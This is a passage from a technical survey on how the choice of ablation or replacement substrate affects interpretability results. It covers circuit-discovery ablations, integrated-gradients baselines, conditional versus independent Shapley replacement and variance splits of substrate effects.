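*MIB*, a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), includes a larger comparison. They ran the same fast search method, which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, with three kinds of ablation, then tested all the resulting circuits with *counterfactual* ablation. The first two columns below show how far the circuits' behaviour was from the full model's on the IOI task, averaged over circuit sizes (0 is best). The last column comes from a model trained to contain a known circuit, and shows how well the search separated that circuit's connections from the others (1 is perfect).

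| Ablation in the search | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Optimal constant | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual ablation scored highest on both ordinary models but lowest on the known circuit, where the test needed no ablation. Mueller and colleagues expected the first result, partly because the search and the test used the same kind of ablation. The known circuit is only one small model, and a more elaborate search with counterfactual ablation scored highest on it (0.81). So the table doesn't show that counterfactual ablation is worse, but part of its large lead on GPT-2 comes from using the same ablation in the search and the test.

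Some circuits fail completely under a different ablation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) finds circuits by replacing activations with counterfactual ones, then tests some of them using mean activations instead. On a task of completing Python documentation, circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B had 0.00 accuracy, while one in Llama-3.2-1B had 0.92.

Changing the ablation method can also remove a finding. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) divides inputs into bands and finds that circuits extracted from one band have a small advantage on that band. The advantage was statistically significant in every model with resampling, in no model with mean ablation, and absent with zero ablation. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations and not from real specialisation.

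Other results depended less on the choice of replacement. When an attention head is ablated, backup heads sometimes compensate, which makes the ablated head look unimportant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for these backups in GPT-2 small and measures how well its ranking identifies them (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Its method scored 0.941 to 0.974 when activations were replaced with zeros, means, resampled values or Gaussian noise. Ablating one head at a time scored 0.603 to 0.753, so the choice among these replacements didn't affect which method did better.

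Two ablation methods can also agree just because they insert nearly the same values. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), the effects of zero and mean ablation had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in most of the language models, whose mean activations were almost exactly zero. In GPT-2, where the means were often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

The amount replaced probably matters too. *Circuit Condensation* suggests that circuits become more sensitive to the type of ablation as more connections are cut. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts Llama models to other languages, removing the selected circuit still did the most damage after a switch from mean to zero ablation, but scores for keeping only the selected heads varied more. Keeping only a small circuit means replacing nearly everything else, so the circuit receives many more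 replaced activations. But the syntactic study replaced only 1 per cent of units at a time, and its results for GPT-2 still depended on the replacement used.

One response is to report how the results depend on the perturbation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures the effects of fixed sets of attention heads under removal and under replacement in two directions, without assuming that one circuit is correct for every perturbation.

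### Where the comparison with inputs breaks down

Ablation replaces activations in the same way that masking an image replaces pixels, and zero is no more neutral for activations than for pixels. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments but calls zero arbitrary and repeats the experiments with the mean. The benchmark results suggest that, as with images, an explanation has an advantage when it is tested with the same kind of replacement used to produce it.

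Realistic substitutes are harder to guarantee inside a model than in its input. Swapping "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower" produces an ordinary sentence. But giving one attention head its activation from the Colosseum sentence, while the others keep theirs from the Eiffel Tower sentence, can create a combination that no sentence would produce, even though each value is realistic on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations away from their natural distribution. Some of these shifts are harmless, but others may lead the model to give the expected answer through a pathway it doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides cases where the harmful interventions are known, so researchers can test methods for detecting them.

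It is also harder to see what a replacement has added when it consists of activations rather than words. A person can notice that "wonderful" makes a review more positive, but a list of activations has no such obvious meaning. And while masking one word leaves the other words unchanged, ablating an attention head changes the activations of later heads, including any backup heads that can take over its role. Ablating a head may therefore have little effect even if the model normally uses it.

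Removing a word and ablating an attention head can also serve different purposes. If a researcher removes a word to explain a prediction, any information about the word that survives is a flaw in the replacement, whereas a researcher who ablates a head may want to keep some information. Miller and colleagues recommend mean ablation for finding the circuit that chooses *which* name to output, because it preserves the signal that a name comes next. They recommend zero ablation if the circuit should also include the mechanism that produces this signal.

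## What measuring the effect of the substrate would require

Studies of image, sound, radar and language models have shown that changing the substrate can change an explanation or reverse a ranking. They rarely compare the size of this effect with that of other changes, such as retraining the same network from a different random start or using another dataset. Measuring how much the substrate matters requires an experiment that varies all of these together and measures how much each contributes to the variation in results.

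### Splitting the variation

Suppose a researcher tests several attribution methods with several substrates and puts the scores in a table, with a row for each substrate and a column for each method. Every score is then a sum of four parts:

y(s, a) = μ + S(s) + A(a) + I(s, a)

Here μ is the average of the whole table, S(s) is the average for substrate s minus μ, and A(a) is the average for attribution method a minus μ. The interaction, I(s, a), is what remains. Squaring each of these three terms and summing over the table gives separate sums of squares for the substrate, the method and the interaction. If every substrate is paired with every method equally often, the three sums add up to the total variation, so each can be expressed as a percentage of it.

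Only the interaction can reorder the methods. Under substrate s, the gap between methods a and b is

y(s, a) − y(s, b) = [A(a) − A(b)] + [I(s, a) − I(s, b)]

Because S(s) cancels out, the gap is the same in every row when there is no interaction. The ranking is therefore also the same in every row, however much the substrate raises or lowers the scores.

The same analysis works with more factors. A full study would also vary the dataset, the architecture, and the size and shape of the regions. A substrate might favour one attribution method on only one architecture, which a two-factor table would not show. Six factors have 15 pairwise interactions and 42 higher-order ones, so in practice a researcher would estimate the pairwise interactions and perhaps a few of the three-way ones, and treat the rest as noise.

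### Eight numbers from a toy example

Šimić and colleagues explain their ranking procedure with a toy example small enough to split by hand. Its scores are values of their index, which is high when a test consistently separates the two ends of a ranking.

| Substrate in the test | Feature ablation | Integrated gradients | Guided Grad-CAM | DeepLIFT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 0.0491 | 0.0450 | 0.0412 | 0.0251 | 0.0401 |
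| Series mean | 0.3099 | 0.4506 | 0.4247 | 0.1605 | 0.3364 |
| Average | 0.1795 | 0.2478 | 0.2330 | 0.0928 | 0.1883 |

One substrate average is 0.14816 above the overall average, and the other is 0.14816 below it. There are eight scores, so the substrate's sum of squares is 8 × 0.14816² = 0.1756. The same calculation gives 0.0295 for the attribution method, and the remaining 0.0233 of the total is the interaction. The substrate therefore accounts for about 77 per cent of the variation, the method for 13 per cent and the interaction for 10 per cent. These percentages illustrate the arithmetic and are not findings about real substrates.

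Which method wins depends on the 10 per cent, not the 77 per cent. Averaged over both rows, integrated gradients beats feature ablation by 0.0683. Under uniform noise, the interaction shifts the gap by 0.0724 towards feature ablation, which puts it ahead by 0.0041. Under the series mean, the interaction adds the same amount to integrated gradients' lead, which grows to 0.1407. Feature ablation drops from first place under uniform noise to third under the series mean, and the rank correlation between the two rows is only 0.4.

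A percentage share also depends on the scale of the scores. Taking logarithms of the eight numbers changes the shares to 90 per cent for the substrate, 9 for the method and 1 for the interaction, but leaves both rankings unchanged. If we replace the scores with their ranks, the substrate's share must be zero, because every row contains the ranks 1 to 4. The method then gets 70 per cent and the interaction 30. The shares computed from ranks are more useful for a question about rankings.

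Šimić and colleagues use the example to show how their weighting handles an unsuitable substrate. The squared weights are 0.2030 for the series mean and 0.0024 for uniform noise. The weighted average ranks are 1.01 for integrated gradients, 2.01 for guided Grad-CAM, 2.98 for feature ablation and 4 for DeepLIFT. This order is the same as under the series mean alone. With equal weights, feature ablation would have come second. (The paper prints the first two averages as 1.017 and 2.017, but its own fractions come to 1.012 and 2.012.)

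That may be a sensible way to choose an attribution method, but it doesn't measure the substrate's effect. Someone who sees only the final ranks can't tell that the two tests disagreed.

### Crossing the factors, and the bill

The toy table has one number in each cell, so the "interaction" includes any chance variation. Feature ablation leads by 0.0041 under uniform noise, and a different random start could easily erase that lead. In the main time-series experiment, the standard deviation between networks of the same design ranged from 0.008 to 0.160 for the leading substrates.

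The remedy is to train each network several times and fill every cell once per training run. The spread within a cell then estimates the chance variation, and an interaction counts only if it is clearly larger than that variation. Using the same test inputs in every cell also helps, because differences between easy and hard inputs then affect all cells alike.

The experiment by Šimić and colleagues is already close to this design. For each test series, the number of perturbation tests is a product:

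5 architectures × 5 training runs × 12 attribution methods × 23 substrates × 2 region sizes × 2 removal orders = 27,600

Their code and trained networks are public, so someone could calculate a variance split without training anything. But the five networks in each group are the best of 30, so they probably differ less than five ordinary training runs would. The attribution methods also all kept their default substrates, so the split would include the effect of the substrate in the test but not in the explanation.

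Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *BASED-XAI*, varied the substrate in both the explanation and the test, using tables of data such as credit records. They count 1,350 experiments: 5 datasets × 3 attribution methods × 5 substrates in the explanation × 3 in the test × 2 kinds of explanation × 3 trials. The two kinds are explanations of single predictions and averages over many of them. The paper lists only four substrates for the explanation, however, which would make 1,080 experiments. Each trial draws new random substrates for the *same* trained network, so the repetition can't show whether a result would hold after retraining.

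A design that covers all of this might look as follows.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Datasets | 4 |
| Architectures | 3 |
| Training runs of each | 5 |
| Attribution methods | 6 |
| Substrates in the explanation | 5 |
| Substrates in the test | 5 |
| Region sizes and shapes | 2 × 2 |
| Removal orders | 2 |

The product is 72,000. With 200 inputs from each dataset, the tests would require 14.4 million removal curves, or 288 million network runs at 20 steps per curve. The tests would share 1.44 million explanations, which would take another 720 million runs at 500 runs each, for a total of about a billion.

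That is a lot of runs, but Pihlgren and Främling report close to a billion for their study of image explanations. The computation needed would be much greater if one of the substrates required a diffusion model to fill every gap. Adding a sixth substrate, both to produce explanations and to test them, would increase the number of explanations by 20 per cent and the number of tests by 44 per cent.

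Some cells would have to stay empty, because plain gradients use no substrate and so can't be computed under five different ones. Only methods that use a substrate, such as occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, can be fully crossed. The others can be included only in the comparison of test substrates.

### Small average effects can hide large ones

Pihlgren and Främling varied nearly every factor except the substrate. They used 34 combinations of sampling scheme, sample size and attribution formula with each of three ways of dividing and masking the image and each of three networks, for a total of 306 combinations. For each one, they scored both whole segments and single pixels.

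Every explanation used the average colour of ImageNet as its substrate. Only the fading at the edges of each patch varied, and on a regular grid the two ways of fading gave almost identical scores. The test filled removed pixels with a similar colour, the average of the picture. All the explanations therefore gained about the same advantage by matching the test, and the study can't show how they would have compared on another substrate.

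The study's main conclusion is that the attribution formula matters little. The results for random masks show what this conclusion can leave out. The scores are symmetric relevance gains, in per cent. Prediction difference analysis (PDA) scores a segment by the average fall in the output when the segment is hidden.

| Random masks per image | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
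| 400 | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 |

The number of masks accounts for about 83 per cent of the variation in this table, the formula for 6 per cent and the interaction between them for 10 per cent. The formula has a small effect on average, but with only 50 masks, LIME and SHAP score less than half as high as RISE. With 400 masks, LIME scores slightly higher than RISE.

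The collapse at 50 masks probably happens because the linear models behind LIME and SHAP have no spare observations to average out the noise. The images have about 49 segments, so each model must estimate 49 coefficients and a constant from 50 observations. PDA and RISE only take averages, so they degrade more gently.

A substrate could likewise have a small effect on average and a large one for a particular network. When Šimić and colleagues enlarged the regions in their time-series experiment, the best index values fell least for the LSTM, by 0.039 on average, compared with 0.079 to 0.095 for the other architectures. But the LSTM was also one of the two architectures for which the ranking of the substrates changed most. Zero, the series mean and the Laplace filter did best with small regions, and harsh substrates such as full random noise did best with large ones.

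### Keeping the two substrates apart

A study that changes the explanation's substrate and the test's substrate at once can't separate their effects, which is Hameed and colleagues' main point. Their explanations use the median of each feature, a sample of training rows, the training rows nearest to the case being explained, or rows from the opposite class. Their tests use the median, a random value of the same feature from the training data, or the most distant value available. They criticise an earlier study of tabular data for testing every explanation with Gaussian blur. Blurring mixes neighbouring values, which makes sense for pixels in a photograph but not for columns in a table, such as age and income.

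Only the median appears in both of their lists. An experiment to measure the advantage of a match should use the same list for both roles, as Blücher and colleagues did when they tested Shapley values with four substrates in each role. The cells where the substrates match then lie on the diagonal of the table, and the advantage is the amount by which those cells exceed the values predicted from the row and column averages.

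Hameed and colleagues also add checks that would be useful in any crossed design. They train a second network on shuffled labels, so that it can't learn anything about the real ones. If the real network's accuracy falls below the second network's during a test, the substrate is probably misleading the real network, and the rest of the curve provides little information about the explanation. They also add four columns of random numbers to the data. A feature that ranks below the best of these is probably unimportant, so changes in accuracy after that point aren't worth interpreting.

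Categorical features need separate treatment. A network usually receives "occupation" as a row of zeros with a single 1, so replacing those numbers one at a time can create a person with two occupations or none. Hameed and colleagues added up the columns' scores, ranked the category as one feature and always replaced it with another valid category, which gave smoother curves. Without this treatment, part of a substrate's apparent effect could come from how the data were encoded.

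For integrated gradients, the substrate in the explanation is the reference image where the path starts. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, propose a path that adds a picture's coarse structure before its fine detail. In an appendix, they compare it with ordinary integrated gradients and with a guided version that avoids steep gradients. They used 500 ImageNet pictures, one ResNet18 and three reference images. The score is insertion minus deletion, and higher is better.

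| Reference image | Integrated gradients | Guided version | Spectral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.1564 | 0.2540 | 0.3453 |
| Average colour | 0.2720 | 0.3320 | 0.3247 |
| Blurred copy | 0.3036 | 0.2884 | 0.3138 |
| Range | 0.147 | 0.078 | 0.032 |

The split looks very different in these real measurements than in the toy scores. The method accounts for 41 per cent of the variation, the reference image for 22 per cent and the interaction between them for 37 per cent. The three methods rank in a different order in every row.

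The spectral version's scores vary least across reference images, and Kim and colleagues conclude from this small range that it is robust to the choice of image. But the range of one method's scores doesn't show whether its rank among the methods changes. With the average colour as the reference, the spectral version falls behind the guided one by 0.007. That gap may be due to chance, since the comparison uses only one network and the table gives no measure of uncertainty.

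The appendix also casts doubt on part of the paper's main comparison, in which the methods start from different reference images. On ImageNet with the same ResNet18, Blur Integrated Gradients scored 0.312 and ordinary integrated gradients 0.159. The first started from a blurred picture and the second from a black one. Giving the ordinary method a blurred reference raised its score to 0.304, so nearly all of the gap could come from the reference image and very little from the method. (The two comparisons may not use exactly the same pictures, since the ordinary method's score with a zero reference differs slightly between them.)

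*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) tested twelve reference images with its own variant of integrated gradients, on a ResNet101 and a transformer called EVA-02. Constant images gave results close to those for the zero default, and other families of images differed more. Twelve references is a good number, but the interaction between method and reference can't be estimated from a single attribution method.

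They argue that their comparisons hold anyway, because all the methods share one reference image. That makes the comparison fair for that reference, but the result may not carry over to another. The three methods in the table above changed places from row to row, even though they shared a reference within each row. Close results are the most likely to change. On tests of faithfulness, the variant's average lead over the next-best method was 0.44 per cent, which even a small interaction could reverse. Its lead in locating objects was about 28 per cent on ImageNet, which is much more likely to hold with a different reference.

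### Scoring explanations without inserting anything

Any faults in a score carry over to a split of its variance. If the score comes from a deletion test, it depends partly on the test's own substrate. Varying that substrate shows how much it affects the score, but not which row of the table is right.

Comparing explanations directly avoids the problem. Hameed and colleagues did this to decide how many training rows an explanation needs as its substrate. They ranked the features using samples of different sizes and compared each ranking with the one from the full training set, using Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of features that two rankings put in the same order. About 50 rows were enough to give similar rankings. Explanations from different substrates could be compared in the same way, without testing them or removing any features.

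How much an explanation seems to change depends on the measure of similarity. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, compared pairs of explanations by the structure of the two maps, the rank correlation of all their values, and the overlap between their 100 highest values. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the rank correlation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.97, but the overlap was 0.31. A researcher could therefore describe the same explanations as almost unchanged or largely different, depending on which measure they reported.

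Their experiment tests robustness to changes in the photograph, which it alters before explaining, and leaves the substrate alone. It covers 240 conditions (3 datasets, 4 networks, 4 attribution methods and 5 alterations) and about 6.4 million explanations. The average stability score was 0.50 for rotating or shifting the picture, 0.56 for changing its brightness or adding noise, and 0.58 for compressing it. Estimates of stability therefore depend on the kind of perturbation. The ranking of the methods seems to depend on it less, since Grad-CAM had the highest average in all 12 combinations of dataset and network.

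The comparison between alterations is less reliable than the number of explanations suggests. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar sensibly discard every pair in which the network's predicted class changed. On average, this left 31 per cent of the pairs for rotation and 35 per cent for noise, but about 1 per cent or less for shifting, brightness and compression. They acknowledge that the contrast is mainly between rotation and noise. Rotation also moves the object, and the scores compare the maps position by position, so an explanation that followed the object perfectly would still get a lower score.

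Neither difficulty arises when only the explanation's substrate changes, because the input and the prediction stay the same. Similarity between maps would therefore be a good measure of how much the substrate alters an explanation, but it can't show whether either explanation is correct.

Kim and colleagues judge an explanation correct if the highest point of its map falls on the labelled object. Averaged over three networks, the spectral map met this criterion in 67 per cent of cases, against 65 per cent for the next-best method. Scoring maps this way requires no substrate, but if a network recognises huskies by the snow, a faithful explanation would score badly because it would highlight the snow instead of the dog. Planted features have a related weakness, since a network may use only part of what the researcher planted.

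Kim and colleagues also use a test that replaces the top-ranked pixels with average values and then retrains the network from scratch. The new network can learn that those values carry no information, so they are no longer strange inputs. The test still needs a substrate, and it evaluates the new network rather than the one the explanations describe.

Hameed and colleagues fit a linear model to synthetic data and treat its coefficients as the true importance of the features. The coefficients are a valid benchmark if "importance" means the coefficient, but the two-feature model had a different correct explanation for each substrate. Researchers therefore have to define what the scores should measure before they can call one substrate better than another.

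### A shared list, unseen data and a meaning for "robust"

The substrate's share depends on which substrates are included. Adding a third substrate to the toy example, one so harsh that every method scored zero, would raise the share from 77 to 84 per cent without changing the order of the methods under the other two. Including near-duplicates would lower it. For example, if the data had an average of zero, listing both zero and the series mean would make the substrates look more alike than they are.

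Studies choose their own lists of substrates: one uses 3 reference images, another uses 12, and a third uses 23 time-series substrates. Their results would be easier to compare if every study included a small common set, perhaps one substrate from each main family: a constant, noise, blur, real values from another example, and generated content. Studies would also need to compute each substrate in the same way, since "zero" means different things after different preprocessing. Researchers could add substrates that suit their own data and report the split with and without them.

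Recommendations also need testing on data that played no part in choosing them. Šimić and colleagues chose their three default substrates using the same five datasets that supply the evidence for them. A fairer check would choose the defaults on four datasets and test them on the fifth. With Wafer held out, the result would probably have been disappointing, because the harshest substrates did best there when averaged over architectures. The check should also hold out whole architectures. Holding out only a few test series from a dataset and network already used to choose the defaults wouldn't show whether a substrate's effect depends on that dataset or network.

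Finally, a claim of robustness needs a threshold for how much results may change. Šimić and colleagues describe the suitability of substrates for the ResNet and Inception networks as robust to region size, but also report that cubic interpolation improved drastically on both when the regions were larger. Both statements may be reasonable, but nobody can check the first without a stated threshold.

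One could define a ranking as robust if no substrate on the list reverses the order of two methods whose average scores differ by more than 0.05. The results for the three versions of integrated gradients would pass. The spectral version leads the ordinary one by an average of 0.084 and beats it with every reference image. The other two pairs do change places, but their average scores differ by less than 0.05. With a threshold of 0.04, the same results would fail, because the guided version leads the ordinary one by an average of 0.047 but does worse with the blurred reference. The researcher therefore has to choose the threshold before seeing the scores.

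## Why knowledge of the data still guides the choice

A crossed experiment can measure how much the substrate matters, but it can't show which substrate a researcher should use, because each involves a different comparison. In the two-feature model, the importance of x₂ is undefined until someone chooses a comparison, and the data alone don't determine which one to choose.

*Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) shows this with climate simulations. The network takes a map of one year's surface air temperature, with 10,512 grid cells, from one of 80 simulations covering 1850 to 2100. The simulations follow the same greenhouse-gas scenario but differ in natural fluctuations such as El Niño. The network predicts that year's global temperature averaged over all 80 simulations, so it has to ignore the fluctuations. Its average error on unseen simulations was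 0.068 °C.

The network predicted 15.4 °C for one map of the year 2022. Mamalakis and colleagues explained this prediction using four reference maps. For each reference map, the scores must add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the 2022 map and for that reference map.

| Reference map | Output for the reference | Sum of the scores | Question answered | Regions that stood out |
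|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | About 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Why isn't the world at 0 °C? | Most of the zone from 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Why is 2022 warmer than the 19th century? | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | Why is 2022 cooler than 2025? | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
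| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | Why is 2022 cooler than the end of the century? | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

Mamalakis and colleagues used two attribution methods, integrated gradients and Deep SHAP (an approximation of Shapley values for neural networks), which gave almost identical maps whenever they shared a reference. Changing the reference, however, changed whether the Himalayas looked important. Mamalakis and colleagues think the two methods agreed because the network was small and nearly linear, so they may not agree on other networks.

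A deletion test couldn't determine which of these rows to use. It might give one of them a steeper curve, but someone studying warming since the 19th century would still need the 1850–1880 reference.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) finds that even a fully known system has more than one correct explanation, as with the two-feature model. It studies a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a small set of known chaotic equations from which the correct sensitivities can be calculated. The attributions fell into three families, each of which matched a different quantity calculated from the equations.

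Mamalakis and colleagues think a classifier needs only one reference, because its classes already define the alternatives. They recommend a reference that carries no signal and makes every class equally likely. Such a reference is hard to find for the audio networks, which had a class even for silence. Equal probabilities also don't prove that a reference carries no signal, because an image with strong evidence for two classes could produce them.

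### What it means for a feature to be missing

Shapley values come from game theory, where the rules of the game determine what the other players earn if one stays out. Most networks have no such rule for a missing input. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, call this the problem of *missingness* and illustrate it with a model that predicts patients' health risks from measurements including blood sugar.

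Zero is often used to represent a missing value, but a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal. Integrated gradients also multiplies each score by the difference between the input and the reference. So if a patient's level were zero, a zero reference would give blood sugar no importance, even if it was the reason the model predicted danger. Black pixels likewise get no importance when the reference image is black.

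Anyone with medical knowledge would notice the mistake, but the numbers alone don't show that a level of zero is dangerous. A typical healthy level would be a more sensible reference, and the explanation would then show why this patient is at greater risk than a healthy one.

### A feature the model never reads

Correlated features make missingness harder to define. Suppose a lender's model is f = x₁, where x₁ is 1 for applicants with a high income and 0 for the rest. The data also include a feature the model does not use, x₂, which is 1 for applicants who live in an expensive district and 0 for the rest. Each feature is 1 for half the applicants, and the two are equal for 90 per cent of them. We want to explain the output for an applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 1.

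*Independent replacement* draws the missing feature from all applicants, whatever the value of the other feature. *Conditional replacement* draws it only from applicants who match on the feature left in place. The model's average output is then:

| Features left in place | Independent | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

A Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over the orders in which the features can be added. With independent replacement, adding x₂ never changes the output, so x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets 0.5. With conditional replacement, x₂ contributes 0.4 when added first and 0 when added second, so it gets 0.2 and x₁ gets 0.3.

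*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the extreme case in which the two features are always equal. Conditional replacement then gives each feature a credit of 0.25, although the model ignores x₂.

They consider this a mistake. They argue that an explanation of a model should treat the model's inputs as causes of its output and show what would happen if someone set an input to a given value. Setting x₂ by hand doesn't change x₁, so the remaining features should keep their ordinary distribution, as in independent replacement. The argument concerns only what the program does with its inputs, so it doesn't depend on how income and district affect each other in the real world.

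In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) also object that features the model doesn't use can receive credit. They add that conditional Shapley values are highly sensitive to sparse data. Suppose no two applicants in a table share a value for any feature, as can happen with incomes recorded to the penny. If we condition on exact matches, any single feature identifies the applicant and so fixes the model's output. Every feature then gets the same score, regardless of how the model uses it.

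### The case for conditional replacement

Replacing some features independently of the others can create records that no real person could have. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of a census record that combines "never married" with "husband". Such records are out of distribution for any model trained on real people's records.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that independent replacement can hide bias. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the first for 98.5 per cent of the data, but independent replacement gave sex a score of zero. Conditional replacement gave similar explanations for both networks.

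The lending example shows why this doesn't settle the dispute. If income and district always agree, a model that uses only income and one that uses only district produce the same output for each real applicant. Conditional replacement gives both models the same explanation, so it can't show which column each one uses. Independent replacement does show this, but it would give district no credit in the income model, even though that model's outputs differ between districts as much as the district model's do.

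Frye and colleagues also tested independent and conditional replacement on synthetic outliers. In a normal record, all 20 features were noisy copies of one hidden value. In an outlier, the first five features copied the opposite value. A model detected the outliers with 100 per cent accuracy, and a correct explanation had to rank those five features highest. Independent replacement failed in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while conditional replacement failed much less often.

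The replacement itself caused the failures, because mixing values from different records created new outliers. This is good evidence against using independent replacement to explain why a record is unusual. However, Frye and colleagues had generated the data, so they knew the exact conditional distribution, which researchers with real records don't know.

In another experiment, they used data on people's use of ten other drugs to predict whether they had taken LSD. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the original model. Conditional values can therefore show how well a feature predicts the outcome, which may differ from how much a particular model uses it.

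*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither kind of replacement is right in general and that the choice should depend on how the explanation will be used. An applicant who wants to know whether moving house would change the lender's decision needs the score of 0 for district, while an auditor checking whether decisions differ by district learns more from the score of 0.2.

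Causal knowledge can also determine how to replace features, as *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes. If two features are correlated because they share a cause, the result is the same as with independent replacement. If the features influence each other, it is the same as with conditional replacement. Either situation can produce the same correlation in a table, so someone has to know where the data came from to tell which applies.

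Researchers still disagree about which version of Shapley values to use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice controversial.

### Which explanations are more stable

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove limits on how much an explanation φ can change when the input or the model changes slightly. For a change of input from x to x′, the limit is

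‖φ(f, x) − φ(f, x′)‖ ≤ g · h · ‖x − x′‖

The factor h depends on the attribution method. With d features, it is 2√d for Shapley values and occlusion, and √d for RISE. The factor g depends on the replacement:

- g = L for a fixed substrate or independent replacement
- g = L + 2BM for conditional replacement

L limits how fast the model's output can change, and B limits the size of the output. M limits how fast the distribution of replacement values can change when the kept features change. Conditional replacement needs this extra term because a small change in the input also changes that distribution.

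If the features are independent, M is 0 and the limits are the same. For two normally distributed features with variance 1 and a positive correlation ρ, the paper's formula gives M = ½√(2ρ/(1 − ρ²)). With L = B = 1, g is 2.2 at a correlation of 0.5, 4.1 at 0.9 and 11 at 0.99. Conditional replacement therefore has the weakest guarantee for strongly correlated features, the case its supporters most want to use it for.

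The advantage reverses when the *model* changes from f to f′:

‖φ(f, x) − φ(f′, x)‖ ≤ h · D

D is the largest difference between the two models' outputs. For conditional replacement, the maximum is taken over only realistic inputs, but for the other two kinds it is taken over every possible input. This helps to explain the census result, because two networks that agree about real people can still disagree about unrealistic inputs, such as husbands who never married.

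These are upper limits, and Lin and colleagues say they are often far too cautious. The proofs also assume that the conditional distribution is known exactly. A stable explanation can still be based on a useless comparison, such as one between each patient and someone whose blood sugar is zero.

### Other ways to choose

Researchers have tried to choose a substrate without knowledge of the data, for example by using a measured criterion such as R-OMS, the least-sensitivity rule or weighting by the CMI. These criteria help reject a substrate that ruins every prediction, but someone still has to choose which criterion to use. Diffusion filling, for example, had the highest R-OMS, yet it can redraw the evidence that a test has removed. Sturmfels and colleagues found that a blurred reference did especially well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them.

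Averaging over several substrates makes an explanation less dependent on any one of them, but the researcher still has to choose which ones to average. Averaging can also produce a comparison that nobody wanted. In the climate example, the scores add up to 1.3 °C with the 19th-century reference and −2.6 °C with the end-of-century reference. The averaged scores add up to −0.65 °C, which isn't the difference from either reference.

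Drawing the references from the training data seems less arbitrary, and it did well when Sturmfels and colleagues tested it by deleting the top-ranked pixels. But *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that this approach often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. Someone also has to choose the training data, and a hospital's records would give a different average for "a typical person" than a sample of the general population would.

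Generated content can avoid impossible combinations. The software package *shapr* (2025) estimates conditional Shapley values because replacing features independently can mislead when they are strongly dependent. But the user has to choose how to estimate the conditional distribution, and each estimator makes its own assumptions about how the features depend on one another. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) compares estimators and advises when to use each. More recent work uses tabular foundation models, large networks trained in advance on many tables.

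Even with a perfect generator, an explanation would compare the input with one particular alternative. If the generator filled in the Himalayas on the 2022 map using the temperatures everywhere else, it would probably produce values close to the real 2022 ones. The explanation would then show what the Himalayas add to the rest of the map, not what they contribute to warming since the 19th century.

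### Training on the perturbed inputs

Remove and Retrain (ROAR), a test by Hooker and colleagues, resembles the retraining test that Kim and colleagues used. It removes the top-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, so that the model is retrained on the same substrate it is tested on, and measures how much accuracy falls.

Sturmfels and colleagues point out that correlated features can make this test misleading. The test measures whether the remaining features can replace the information that was removed, not whether the original model used it. In the lending example, a correct explanation ranks income first. If the test removes income and retrains the model, the new model can use district instead and still get 90 per cent of cases right. If the two features always matched, accuracy wouldn't fall at all, and the correct explanation would look worthless.

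In *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, Brocki and Chung (2023) retrain the network only once. They set random pixels and small squares to zero in about half of the training batches, then use the resulting network for every explanation and test. Accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 (small photographs), 1.5 on ImageNet and 2.0 on Food101 (food pictures).

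The training also changed which attribution methods did best. These are some of the results for Food101, where a larger gap between the two removal orders is better:

| Attribution method | Ordinary training | Training with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Squared SmoothGrad | 31.2 | 31.3 |
| SmoothGrad × input, signed | 30.3 | 69.4 |
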